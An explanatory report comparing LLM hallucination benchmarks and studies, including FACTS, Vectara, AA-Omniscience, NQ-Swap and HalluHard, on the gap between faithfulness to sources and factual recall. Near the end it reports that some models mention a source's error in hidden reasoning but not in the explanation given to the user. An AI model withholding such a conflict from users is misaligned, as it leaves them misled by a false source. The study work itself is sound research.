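| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 13.3 | 64.3 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 1.4 | 77.6 | 22 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 14.0 | 35.5 | 56 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.8 | 29.0 | 31.3 | 42.2 | 40 |
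| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 | 67.6 | 49.6 | 16 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1 | 20.4 | 45.1 | 37.2 | 35 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8 | 33.2 | 29.9 | 47.4 | 37 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 | 7.9 | 63.6 | 34 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 | 11.3 | 48.7 | 46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 | 3.8 | 53.6 | 45 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1 | 15.8 | 14.4 | 18.4 | 70 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 1.9 | 58.2 | 41 |
| o4 mini | 29.3 | 20.5 | 10.5 | 22.9 | 69 |

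OpenAI's o3 scores 26 points higher than Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on closed-book questions but 34 points lower on grounded answers. Of the 15 models, o3 ranks fourth on the closed-book test and fourteenth on the grounding test, while Flash ranks ninth and second. The 95% confidence intervals for these scores are about two points either way, so sampling error can't explain the gaps.

An overall average can hide such differences. On the combined FACTS Score, o3 gets 52.0 and Claude 4.5 Opus gets 51.3. But o3 scores 36.2 on grounding and 57.1 on the parametric test, while Claude scores 62.1 and 30.6. A company that used the overall score to choose a model for summarising contracts would see almost no difference between them.

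### How closely the FACTS ranks agree

Spearman's rank correlation summarises the agreement across all 15 models. For each model, let *d* be the difference between its two ranks. With *n* models, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The squared differences between the grounding and parametric ranks add up to 402, and o3 alone accounts for 100 of them. This gives

ρ = 1 − (6 × 402) / (15 × 224) = 0.28

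With only 15 models, the estimated correlation is very uncertain. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.7, which includes both no relation and a fairly strong one. This overlaps with the corresponding interval for the 17 open models of 2024, about 0.3 to 0.9, so the two studies don't show that the correlation has weakened. Removing a single model can also change the estimate a great deal, to 0.41 without o3 or 0.13 without Gemini 2.5 Pro.

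Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the models as independent, but they come from only four companies. Models from one company often have similar profiles, as the open families did in 2024. For example, all four Claude models rank between fifth and ninth on grounding and between eighth and thirteenth on parametric knowledge.

Random error in the tests is unlikely to be the main reason for the low correlation. The models' scores span 45 points on grounding and 61 on parametric knowledge, far more than the confidence intervals. Scores on closed-book tests can also be very stable. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between net scores on the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience. A correlation near 0.3 between two different tests therefore suggests they measure largely different things.

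Systematic error by the judges is harder to rule out. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 are judges in FACTS Grounding and also rank second and third on it. They may be good at the task, or each may score text like its own more highly. A general preference for models from the same developer can't be the whole explanation, because two OpenAI models, o3 and o4 mini, come last.

### The effect of abstention

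FACTS Parametric ranks models by accuracy, so it gives them no credit for abstaining. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet have almost the same parametric score, about 30%, but Flash abstains on 5% of the questions and Sonnet on 31%. Flash therefore gives about 64 wrong answers per hundred questions, and Sonnet about 40.

GPT-5 mini is the extreme case. It is second from last on accuracy, but 49.6% of the answers it gives are right, a slightly higher share than for Claude 4.1 Opus, which gets twice as many questions right overall. It also gives the fewest wrong answers in the table. Cheng and colleagues make the same point with o3 and GPT-5. The accuracy of o3 is slightly higher, but GPT-5 abstains more often and is right in 64% of its attempts, compared with 58% for o3.

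The correlation with grounding changes only moderately with how abstention is treated. It is 0.34 when the closed-book ranks use attempted accuracy, and about 0.42 when they use the share of all questions answered wrongly. Both values are well within the uncertainty of the original estimate. The rise makes some sense, since a model that avoids unsupported claims about a document might also avoid guessing from memory, but 15 models are too few to confirm it.

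Abstention also can't explain the contrast between o3 and Flash, because both nearly always answer. Only a third of Flash's answers are correct. It has much less of the tested knowledge than o3, but is far more faithful to a source document.

### The other two FACTS tests

The other FACTS tests also give the model material to work from, so their scores might correlate with grounding scores. In FACTS Search the model can look things up on the web, and in FACTS Multimodal it answers questions about an image. The rank correlations below are calculated from the same table of results.

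| | Grounding | Parametric |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Multimodal | 0.54 | 0.54 |

A model's rank on grounding barely predicts its rank on search. Gemini 2.5 Pro is first on grounding and thirteenth on search, and Flash is second on grounding and last on search. A model can fail the search test without misreporting anything it has read, because it must also plan queries and combine facts from several pages. The judge compares its final answer with a reference instead of checking each claim against a document.

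The image test correlates equally with the other two tests. This fits its design, because a question such as when a pictured locomotive entered service requires a model both to read the picture and to know about trains. But both correlations are about as uncertain as the 0.28 correlation between grounding and parametric knowledge.

Newer models have since taken the lead on parts of the leaderboard, which Kaggle hosts. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reported in March that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on both parametric knowledge, with 78.9%, and search, with 85.6%. Both scores are about two points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's in December. These gains don't show whether grounding improved too, because the two can move in opposite directions. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the parametric score rose by 13 points while the grounding score fell by five.

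### Vectara and AA-Omniscience in late 2026

For the newest models, people often compare two published hallucination rates, Vectara's for summaries and AA-Omniscience's for closed-book questions. Some models look excellent on one and terrible on the other:

| Model | Vectara rate, as reported | AA-Omniscience rate | AA-Omniscience version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 12.1% | 4.3% | 1.1 |
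| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.6% | 94% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4.2% | 96.5%, as reported | 1 |

The two rates rank the models in opposite orders. This is not evidence of a general rule, because the comparison covers only three models from two developers, and they were picked for being unusual.

Some of the figures are also better sourced than others. The Vectara rates are second-hand. Artificial Analysis's own leaderboard confirms Argon's low rate, listing it as 4% at the "High" setting. The 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro also comes directly from Artificial Analysis (2026), which published it in April for the "Max" setting. A fair comparison would use the same setting on both leaderboards, since a model may summarise or abstain differently when it reasons more.

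The 96.5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the least certain figure. Vals AI (2026), another company that tests models, evaluated V4.1 Flash on 10 September, but in April Artificial Analysis had reported a nearly identical rate, 96%, for an older model, V4 Flash. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested an updated build of V4 Flash and reported a net score of −16, seven points better than before, entirely because of fewer hallucinations.

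The size of that change in the hallucination rate follows from the published scores. Let *S* be the net score divided by 100, *H* the hallucination rate and *c* the accuracy, all as fractions. Wrong answers make up *H*(1 − *c*) of all questions, so

*S* = *c* − *H*(1 − *c*)

and therefore

*c* = (*S* + *H*) / (1 + *H*)

The April build of V4 Flash had a net score of −23 and a hallucination rate of 96%, so it got (−0.23 + 0.96) / 1.96, or about 37%, of the questions right and about 60% wrong. If accuracy was still 37% in the July build, which had a net score of −16, that build got about 53% wrong and its hallucination rate was 53 / 63, or about 85%.

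Two builds sold under the same name differed by about 11 points. If the 96.5% for V4.1 Flash is right, the next release lost all of that improvement. Alternatively, someone may have attached the older model's rate to the newer one. Until it is clear which build the 96.5% belongs to, V4 Pro is a better example of a model with a low Vectara rate and a very high AA-Omniscience rate.

Argon's rate comes from version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which leaves out many easy questions, while both DeepSeek rates come from version 1. Artificial Analysis has also upgraded its judge models since April. These changes might move a rate by several points, but they are very unlikely to explain a 90-point gap.

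### Why the two rates can't be subtracted

It is tempting to subtract Argon's 4.3% from its 12.1% and conclude that it hallucinates about eight points more when summarising than when answering from memory. The result has no meaning, because the rates are fractions of different things:

- Vectara rate = summaries flagged as unsupported / passages summarised
- AA-Omniscience rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly

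The AA-Omniscience rate therefore depends on how much a model knows as well as how often it is wrong. Suppose two models each give 15 wrong answers per hundred questions. One gets 80 right and abstains on five, so its rate is 15 / 20, or 75%. The other gets 40 right and abstains on 45, so its rate is 15 / 60, or 25%. If both have a Vectara rate of 10%, subtracting it from the AA-Omniscience rate gives 65 points for the first model and 15 for the second, although the two models make errors equally often on each test.

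Abstention also affects the rates differently. A model always lowers its AA-Omniscience rate when it says it doesn't know instead of giving a wrong answer, but declining to summarise passages lowers its Vectara rate only if it would have hallucinated on those passages more often than on the rest.

This accounts for much of the contrast between Argon and V4 Pro. By the formula above, V4 Pro got about 43% of the questions right and 53% wrong, so it almost never abstained. Argon got about 48% right and 2% wrong. The gap in knowledge is probably larger than five points, since Argon was tested on the harder version, but clearly much smaller than the gap in hallucination rates. The two models differ mainly in whether they abstain when they can't answer correctly, a choice that rarely arises when a model summarises a readable passage.

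Converting both rates to errors per hundred attempts would give them comparable denominators. Argon would then have about 12 flagged summaries per hundred passages and about two wrong answers per hundred questions, while V4 Pro would have about nine flagged summaries and 53 wrong answers. A model's two figures still can't meaningfully be subtracted from each other, because a summary makes several claims and can fail on any of them, while a short answer makes only one. The developers of both tests also chose difficult material, and easier questions or shorter passages would give different gaps between the two figures. The converted figures can be used to compare Argon with V4 Pro on either task, but not to decide which task a model does better.

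## Experiments on why a model can be strong on one and weak on the other

An experiment can isolate why a model does well on factuality and badly on faithfulness, or the reverse, by changing one thing and keeping everything else the same. A leaderboard can't show the cause, because its models differ in size, training data and tuning all at once. Researchers have run such experiments for most of the proposed causes, but some of the evidence comes from comparing different models or questions, where something else could explain the result.

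| Proposed cause | What researchers changed | What they only compared |
|---|---|---|
| Facts missing from memory | Whether the model gets a retrieved passage | Rare and popular facts, small and large models |
| Conflict between source and memory | The answer in the source, the passages in the training set | Small and large models |
| Memorised phrases | Nothing | Small and large models, base and tuned models |
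| Fine-tuning | The training examples | Nothing |
| Reasoning before answering | Whether reasoning is on or off | Reasoning models and their predecessors |

### Facts missing from memory

A model that stores few facts will do badly on closed-book questions but can still report a document accurately, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in the FACTS tests.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, studied which facts models store. Their dataset, PopQA, contains about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata, a database that records each fact as a subject, a relationship and an object. They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page and tested ten models from the GPT-3, GPT-Neo and OPT families on the questions.

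Models did better on popular subjects, and most of the larger models' lead came from those subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, one with 20 billion got 16%, and GPT-3 got 19%. Some of these correct answers were probably guesses, since a model can often infer a nationality from a name.

The researchers then gave each model one Wikipedia paragraph that a search system had found for the question. The results below are for GPT-3 with one of these search systems, as shares of all questions.

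| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong without it | 17% | 49% |

Adding a retrieved paragraph raised accuracy from about 34% to 41%, but it also turned a tenth of the answers from right to wrong. The paragraph contained the correct answer for 88% of the questions it fixed and for only 14% of those where it introduced an error. The best system retrieved a paragraph only for less popular subjects and reached 46.5%, 5.3 points above any system that treated all questions alike.

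The effect of retrieval was tested directly, because the same model answered the same questions with and without the paragraph. The effect of popularity is only inferred, since popular and obscure subjects may differ in other ways. These models are also old. In newer ones, some rare facts seem to be stored but hard to recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested models on facts they had stored, and found that reasoning before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

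Missing knowledge alone doesn't explain why a model gives a wrong answer when it could abstain. Kalai and colleagues attribute these wrong answers to training and grading that reward guessing.

### Sources that contradict the model's memory

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by editing the source. One of their items works like this:

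1. The question is "Who did US fight in world war 1?" The passage says that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, and the model correctly answers "Germany". The researchers dropped any question that a model got wrong at this stage.
2. Software replaces "Germany" throughout the passage with another place, Taiwan.
3. The model answers again. "Taiwan" follows the passage, "Germany" repeats the old answer, and anything else counts as "other".

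If *p*ₒ is the share of old answers and *p*ₛ the share of substituted ones, the memorisation ratio is

*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

A model that gives 20 old answers, 50 substituted ones and 30 others has a ratio of 20/70, or 29%.

The main model, a version of Google's T5 fine-tuned on the Natural Questions dataset, had a ratio of 29.5% on questions from its training set and 1.5% on questions whose answers had never appeared in that set. On familiar questions, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% for a T5 model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

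Longpre and colleagues also found that T5 ignored the source more often after fine-tuning on less relevant passages, which often lacked the answer. When they added passages with swapped answers to the training set, the ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%, while accuracy on the training questions fell from 70.9% to 64.9%. How much a model relies on a source therefore depends partly on whether sources were useful during its training.

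The NQ-Swap score in the Hallucinations Leaderboard is the share of questions for which the model gives the substituted answer. It includes questions whether or not the model could answer the original version, and it counts old answers the same as other mistakes. This may explain why larger models relied more on memory in Longpre's experiment but scored higher on NQ-Swap. The invented figures below show how both can happen.

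| | Old answer | Substituted answer (NQ-Swap score) | Other | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10 | 25 | 65 | 29% |
| Large model | 40 | 50 | 10 | 44% |

The large model understands passages better, so it makes fewer "other" mistakes and gives both the original and the substituted answer more often. Even careful readers would not score 100%, because swapping answers leaves some passages garbled. When the researchers tested themselves, they found the substituted answer 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the original answer in unaltered passages.

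Recent models side with the source more often when it is plausible. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) selected 86 advanced multiple-choice questions in psychology, economics and health that each of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a source. A language model then wrote a document supporting a wrong option for each question. Given these documents, the five models overall chose the wrong option in most cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept to the correct answer most often, while a Gemini model behaved more like the two open-weight models.

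The contrast with T5 is hard to interpret because Longpre's team had fine-tuned T5 on many of the questions and changed only a name or number in each passage. Models in both studies seemed less likely to follow implausible passages. Luo's models mostly did not follow the documents in FaithEval, an older benchmark with obviously false claims. When Longpre's team made passages absurd by replacing a date or number with a name, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions.

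*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that a passage was less likely to change a model's answer if the fact was disputed or tended to change over time. These traits predicted resistance to the passage better than the fact's popularity did. This is unhelpful for retrieval, because a model's memory is most likely to be out of date on facts that change. But the finding comes from comparing different facts, so it doesn't prove that changeability causes the resistance.

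### Memorised phrases

MemoTrap, one of the instruction tasks in the Hallucinations Leaderboard, tests whether a model repeats a memorised phrase when the instructions ask for something else. For example, a model asked to complete "Better late than" so that it ends with "early" makes this error if it writes the familiar ending, "never".

Hong and colleagues found that accuracy on MemoTrap fell as models got larger in every family they compared. Besides the drop in GPT-Neo, it fell from 74% to 51% in Bloom, from 39% to 36% in Llama-2 and from 50% to 41% in Llama-2-Chat. All seven tuned models scored 4 to 22 points higher than their base models. Tuning therefore seems to make models less likely to fall back on familiar phrases, even the Mistral and Falcon models that became worse at keeping to a supplied text.

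Models within a family are otherwise similar, so size is a likely cause of the decline. This is still an inference, because nobody changed how strongly a given model had memorised a phrase. The largest model had only 13 billion parameters and far less instruction training than current models, which may not show the same decline.

### Training that improves one skill and harms another

To test whether instruction-following and faithfulness conflict, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on grounded tasks, then on general instructions. The second stage raised its instruction-following score from 0.30 to 0.74, but lowered its faithfulness score from 0.82 to 0.55 on summaries and other answers in its own words. Longer answers don't explain the whole drop, because faithfulness also fell substantially among short ones.

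They then started from Vicuna-7B, which had already had instruction tuning, and tried several kinds of further training.

| Further training | Instruction-following | Faithfulness of answers in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Grounded tasks only | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Grounded tasks and instructions mixed | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Mixed, then the model's own best answers | 0.77 | 0.92 |

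For the last row, the researchers generated several answers to each prompt, scored them for both properties and trained the model on 2,000 of the best. Mixing the two kinds of data had already removed most of the conflict, which suggests the conflict came from what was missing from each stage's data. The instruction data, for instance, contained no examples with a supplied text, so this stage trained the model only to answer without one.

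The 0.92 may be inflated, because SummaC helped to pick the training answers and also scored the results. The experiment covered only two small models and didn't measure factuality.

A newer experiment comes closer to separating faithfulness from factuality. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes answers and a larger teacher model corrects it token by token. The student, Qwen3-4B, answered questions about scientific papers. For each test question, the researchers also edited the fact that determined the answer, so that the paper supported a different answer.

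| Training | Correct on original papers | Correct on edited papers | Old answer kept | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 69.8 |
| Standard distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 57.0 |
| Distillation with paired papers | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 | 65.4 |
| Distillation, teacher sees the key passage | 60.6 | 52.6 | 14.8 | 76.0 |

The "old answer kept" column covers questions that the model answered correctly from the original paper. Standard distillation made the student more accurate on original papers but less responsive to the content of the paper it was given. A test that used only original papers would have shown an improvement, because a student can answer correctly on those either by reading or from memory. The extra tendency to keep old answers was about 5 points where the student had only weakly favoured the original answer without a paper, and about 20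 points where it had strongly favoured it.

The last two rows show that a model can gain accuracy without losing faithfulness. Training on pairs of papers that support different answers to the same question recovered part of the lost faithfulness. Showing the teacher the passage that contained the answer improved all four measures beyond their starting values. Because the rest of the training stayed fixed, this is strong evidence that these changes caused the improvements, though only for small student models. The same pattern appeared on a second dataset after standard distillation.

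Fine-tuning can also damage factuality directly. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training examples containing facts new to the model. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times, with varied prompts and some random sampling, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on closed-book questions, varying the share of unknown facts with the number of examples fixed.

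The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes through the data it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. Across the training runs, accuracy roughly followed

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

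where *k* and *u* are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If a tenth of the set consists of learned unknown facts, accuracy falls by about 0.8 points. In the extreme case, 50 passes through nothing but unknown facts left the model with 55.8% accuracy on the facts it had originally known best. The same amount of training on well-known facts left it with 98.4%.

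Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a habit of giving answers that its own knowledge doesn't support. The results of a remedy they tried fit this explanation. They took a training set in which half the answers were unknown to the model and replaced those answers with "I don't know". With training stopped at the best point, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That is 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong after training on the original answers. Relabelling therefore lost seven correct answers per hundred questions but avoided 35 wrong ones, which raised the net score (right minus wrong) from −14 to about 14.

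The experiment was controlled, but it tested only one model on short questions without a source, and it doesn't show what happens to faithfulness. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) notes that most work on the problem also focuses on closed-book questions. Developers have taken the finding seriously. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta matched the instruction-tuning examples for Llama 3 to what the model already knew.

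### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models, called reasoning models, write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In early 2025, Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reported hallucination rates of 14.3% for summaries by R1, a reasoning model, and 3.9% for summaries by V3, its non-reasoning predecessor. Vectara also scored the summaries with pairs of judge models and repeated the comparison for two OpenAI models, o1 (reasoning) and GPT-4o (non-reasoning). The table gives the hallucination rates in percent.

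| Scorer | R1 | V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 14.3 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

R1 did worse than V3 with every scorer, but the gap was much smaller with the judge models than with HHEM. For the OpenAI pair, the judge models ranked the two models in the opposite order from HHEM.

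Vectara's follow-up, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, tested whether R1's reasoning caused its hallucinations. When Vectara put R1's reasoning into V3's prompt, V3's hallucination rate fell slightly, to 3.3%. Telling V3 to think step by step lowered it to 1.5%. The reasoning text therefore doesn't seem to cause the errors, and Vectara suspects R1's training instead.

Five people then checked 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged one model's summary but not the other's. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's, but classed 33 of R1's and seven of V3's as benign. For example, R1 described a show as South Korean and a film as animated when the articles didn't say so. That leaves 13 of R1's summaries and 12 of V3's with more serious errors. The sample included only articles on which HHEM's verdicts differed, so these counts are not error rates, but they suggest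 that R1's high score came largely from true additions, which reduce faithfulness but not factuality.

R1 and V3 differ in their training as well as in whether they reason, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Other comparisons have the same weakness. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found higher hallucination rates in R1 and several other reasoning models than in their non-reasoning counterparts. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning generally reduced hallucination on factual questions if developers had first fine-tuned the model on worked examples, but added errors if they had skipped that step.

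Hybrid models, which can answer with reasoning on or off, allow a cleaner test because the parameters stay the same. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B this way and found that reasoning let them reach closed-book answers they otherwise missed. It measured the chance that at least one of several attempts was right, so it doesn't show how often a single answer would mislead a user. Even a model that already reasons may not make full use of reasoning on closed-book questions. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B's scores on two closed-book datasets by 1.1 and 1.3 points.

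Reasoning helps less when the model receives misleading text. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) switched reasoning on and off in a Qwen model and a Hunyuan model. With no added text, reasoning raised accuracy by 9.9 points for Qwen and 13.0 for Hunyuan. With misleading text, the gain shrank to 2 or 3 points for Qwen, and reasoning made Hunyuan less accurate when it received two misleading texts. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) ran a similar test on three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B. The models responded almost identically to sources with valid statistics and sources with impossible ones, whether or not they reasoned.

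Reasoning can therefore improve a model's factuality on closed-book questions without making it better at handling a bad source. Its effect on summaries is less clear. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) compared several ways of prompting for reasoning, along with GPT-5, which reasons internally. GPT-5's summaries were the most faithful, but the comparison covers different methods and models, so the difference may not be due to reasoning alone. Summaries closer to the human reference tended to have lower faithfulness scores, with a correlation of −0.685. Many human references contain details that the source doesn't support, which may explain the correlation.

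### Favouring words from the source

Some methods raise faithfulness while the model is writing, without retraining it. At each step, a language model scores every possible next token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method of the same name that adds a bonus δ to the score of each token that occurs in the source. This multiplies the token's weight by *e*^δ before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

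In the bridge example, suppose for simplicity that each year is one token, and that after "the bridge opened in" a model gives 1937 a probability of 70% and 1936, the year in the article, 30%. A bonus of 2 multiplies the weight of 1936 by about 7.4, from 0.30 to 2.22. Its probability rises to 2.22 / (2.22 + 0.70), or 76%, so the model will probably write the article's date.

The simplest version of the method uses a fixed bonus. A second version makes the bonus larger when the source strongly changes the model's predictions. A third gives more of the bonus to the source words that seem most relevant at that point in the text.

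Zhang and colleagues tested all three on open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The table compares the best version of their method with the best of three rival decoding methods on Llama 3 8B.

| Test | Best rival | Context-Fidelity Boosting |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, automatic consistency score | 94.6 | 97.2 |
| XSum summaries, automatic consistency score | 51.9 | 66.9 |
| Questions where source and memory agree, accuracy | 66.8 | 73.4 |
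| NQ-Swap, accuracy | 86.5 | 34.9 |

Human raters also scored the third version higher for faithfulness, at 4.31 out of 5 on a mixture of summaries and NQ-Swap answers, compared with 4.03 for the better of two alternatives. The main results show an advantage over other methods but don't include ordinary decoding, so they don't show how much the technique improves an unmodified model. The technique also needs access to token scores inside the model, so most users of closed commercial models can't apply it.

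Context-Fidelity Boosting may score low on NQ-Swap because promoting source words isn't always enough to overcome a strongly remembered answer. ADACAD, which scored higher, also suppresses answers that come from memory, using the difference between the model's predictions with and without the source. Context-Fidelity Boosting has another limit when its bonus is fixed, because a fixed bonus can't help the model choose between two answers that both occur in the source. In one of the paper's examples, an article gives the length of the Great Wall of China as 21,196 kilometres and mentions an older estimate of 8,850. A fixed bonus promotes both numbers equally, so only the version that weighs relevance can favour the newer one.

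### What happens when the source is false

The substituted answers in NQ-Swap are nearly always false. ADACAD's 86.5% therefore means that Llama 3 8B repeated the false answer to 86.5% of the questions, leaving at most 13.5% that it could have answered truthfully. If *F* is the share of faithful answers to questions with a false source, and *T* the share of true ones, then

*T* ≤ 1 − *F*

Any method that makes a model more faithful lowers this ceiling. If the model always gives either the source's answer or the true one, each point gained in faithfulness is a point lost in factuality. If it also gives garbled answers, faithfulness can rise for a while by replacing those answers, without reducing factuality. A low NQ-Swap score doesn't show that a model is factual, because the model may be wrong in some other way.

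Reporting sources accurately improves a model's factuality overall only if the sources are right more often than its memory. GPT-3 answered 19% of the least popular PopQA questions correctly from memory, so even a poor source would help. If a model knows 95% of the answers in some area, a source has to be right more than 95% of the time to help. This is why retrieval worked best when Mallen and colleagues limited it to less popular subjects.

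Researchers can also train a system to check both faithfulness and factuality. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) describes a reward model, which scores answers during another model's training. The reward model checks whether the documents support each sentence, then uses its own knowledge to check whether the sentence is true. The second check can catch a sentence that faithfully repeats a false claim from a document, but only if the reward model has learned the relevant fact.

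The trade-off applies to a bare answer such as "1936". A model can avoid the trade-off by pointing out the source's error, but current models often don't. In Luo's multiple-choice test, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. The Gemini model and the two open-weight models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning, which many chat interfaces hide, than in the explanation they gave the user.

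Luo and colleagues also gave the models realistic tasks based on false documents, from updating personal notes to drafting an official leaflet. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models. GPT-5.4 refused less often, and when it did the work, it corrected the false claim more often than any other model. None of the five models consistently became more cautious as the subject, the document's apparent authority and the stakes made an error more dangerous.

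## Studies of realistic use with search and citations

Many chatbots and research tools now search the web or a database, read what they find, and reply with citations. Their answers should be both faithful to the sources and factually correct. The model also has to cite the right source, which summarisation tests don't measure because the user supplies the document.

Suppose a user asks when the Golden Gate Bridge opened, and the search returns the travel article with the wrong year, 1936. The reply can fail in four ways.

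| Failure | Example reply | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | 1938, citing an article that nobody published | No | Nothing to check | No |
| Unsupported claim | 1938, citing the travel article | Yes | No | No |
| False source | 1936, citing the travel article | Yes | Yes | No |
| True claim, wrong citation | 1937, citing the travel article | Yes | No | Yes |

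A reader can detect an invented source by looking up the citation, and an unsupported claim by reading the cited page. A reader who does both will still accept 1936, because only independent evidence about the bridge shows that the article is wrong. A factuality check alone passes 1937, even though the linked article gives a different year. FACTS Search grades only the final answer, so a correct answer with a bad citation gets full marks.

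### HalluHard

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) checked the citations that models give over a whole conversation. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, research and medicine and 200 in programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools. The research questions draw on abstracts of scientific papers, half of them famous and half with only 5 to 30 citations. The medical questions draw on published guidelines.

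For law, research and medicine, the test works like this:

1. The model answers the opening question, with an instruction to cite a source for every factual claim.
2. Another language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question. It does this twice, so each conversation has three answers.
3. Software picks up to five cited claims from each answer, searches for the sources and downloads their full text, including PDFs.
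4. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, decides whether the source exists exactly as cited and whether it fully supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination.

The hallucination rate is the number of failed claims divided by the number checked. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the opening questions in each of these three subjects, which gives at most 1,500 claims per model and subject. In programming, the judge instead checks each response for packages or functions that don't exist, and a response fails if it contains even one.

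These are the rates, in percent, for the two models that the researchers tested both with and without search.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
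| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Opus with search had the lowest average of all 17 configurations in the paper. Search helped both Opus and GPT-5.2 greatly in research and medicine. With search, GPT-5.2's rate rose slightly in law and Opus's rose slightly in programming, but chance could explain both increases. Both models are about a year old, and two models are too few to show how much search helps in general.

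In three of the four subjects, the 30% average is a share of claims, not of answers. If claims failed independently at that rate, 17% of answers with five claims would have no failures, though the real share is probably higher because failures cluster. The tests are also strict. A citation with the wrong year counts as a failure, just like an invented one, and so does a claim that its source only partly supports.

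In one failed claim, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists, but according to it, SimpleQA only includes questions whose answers don't change over time. Most failed claims are errors of this kind. The table below breaks down the failed claims on research questions as percentages of all claims checked. The middle column is the total minus the bad citations.

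| Model | Bad citation | Correct citation, claim not fully supported | All failed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 52.6 |

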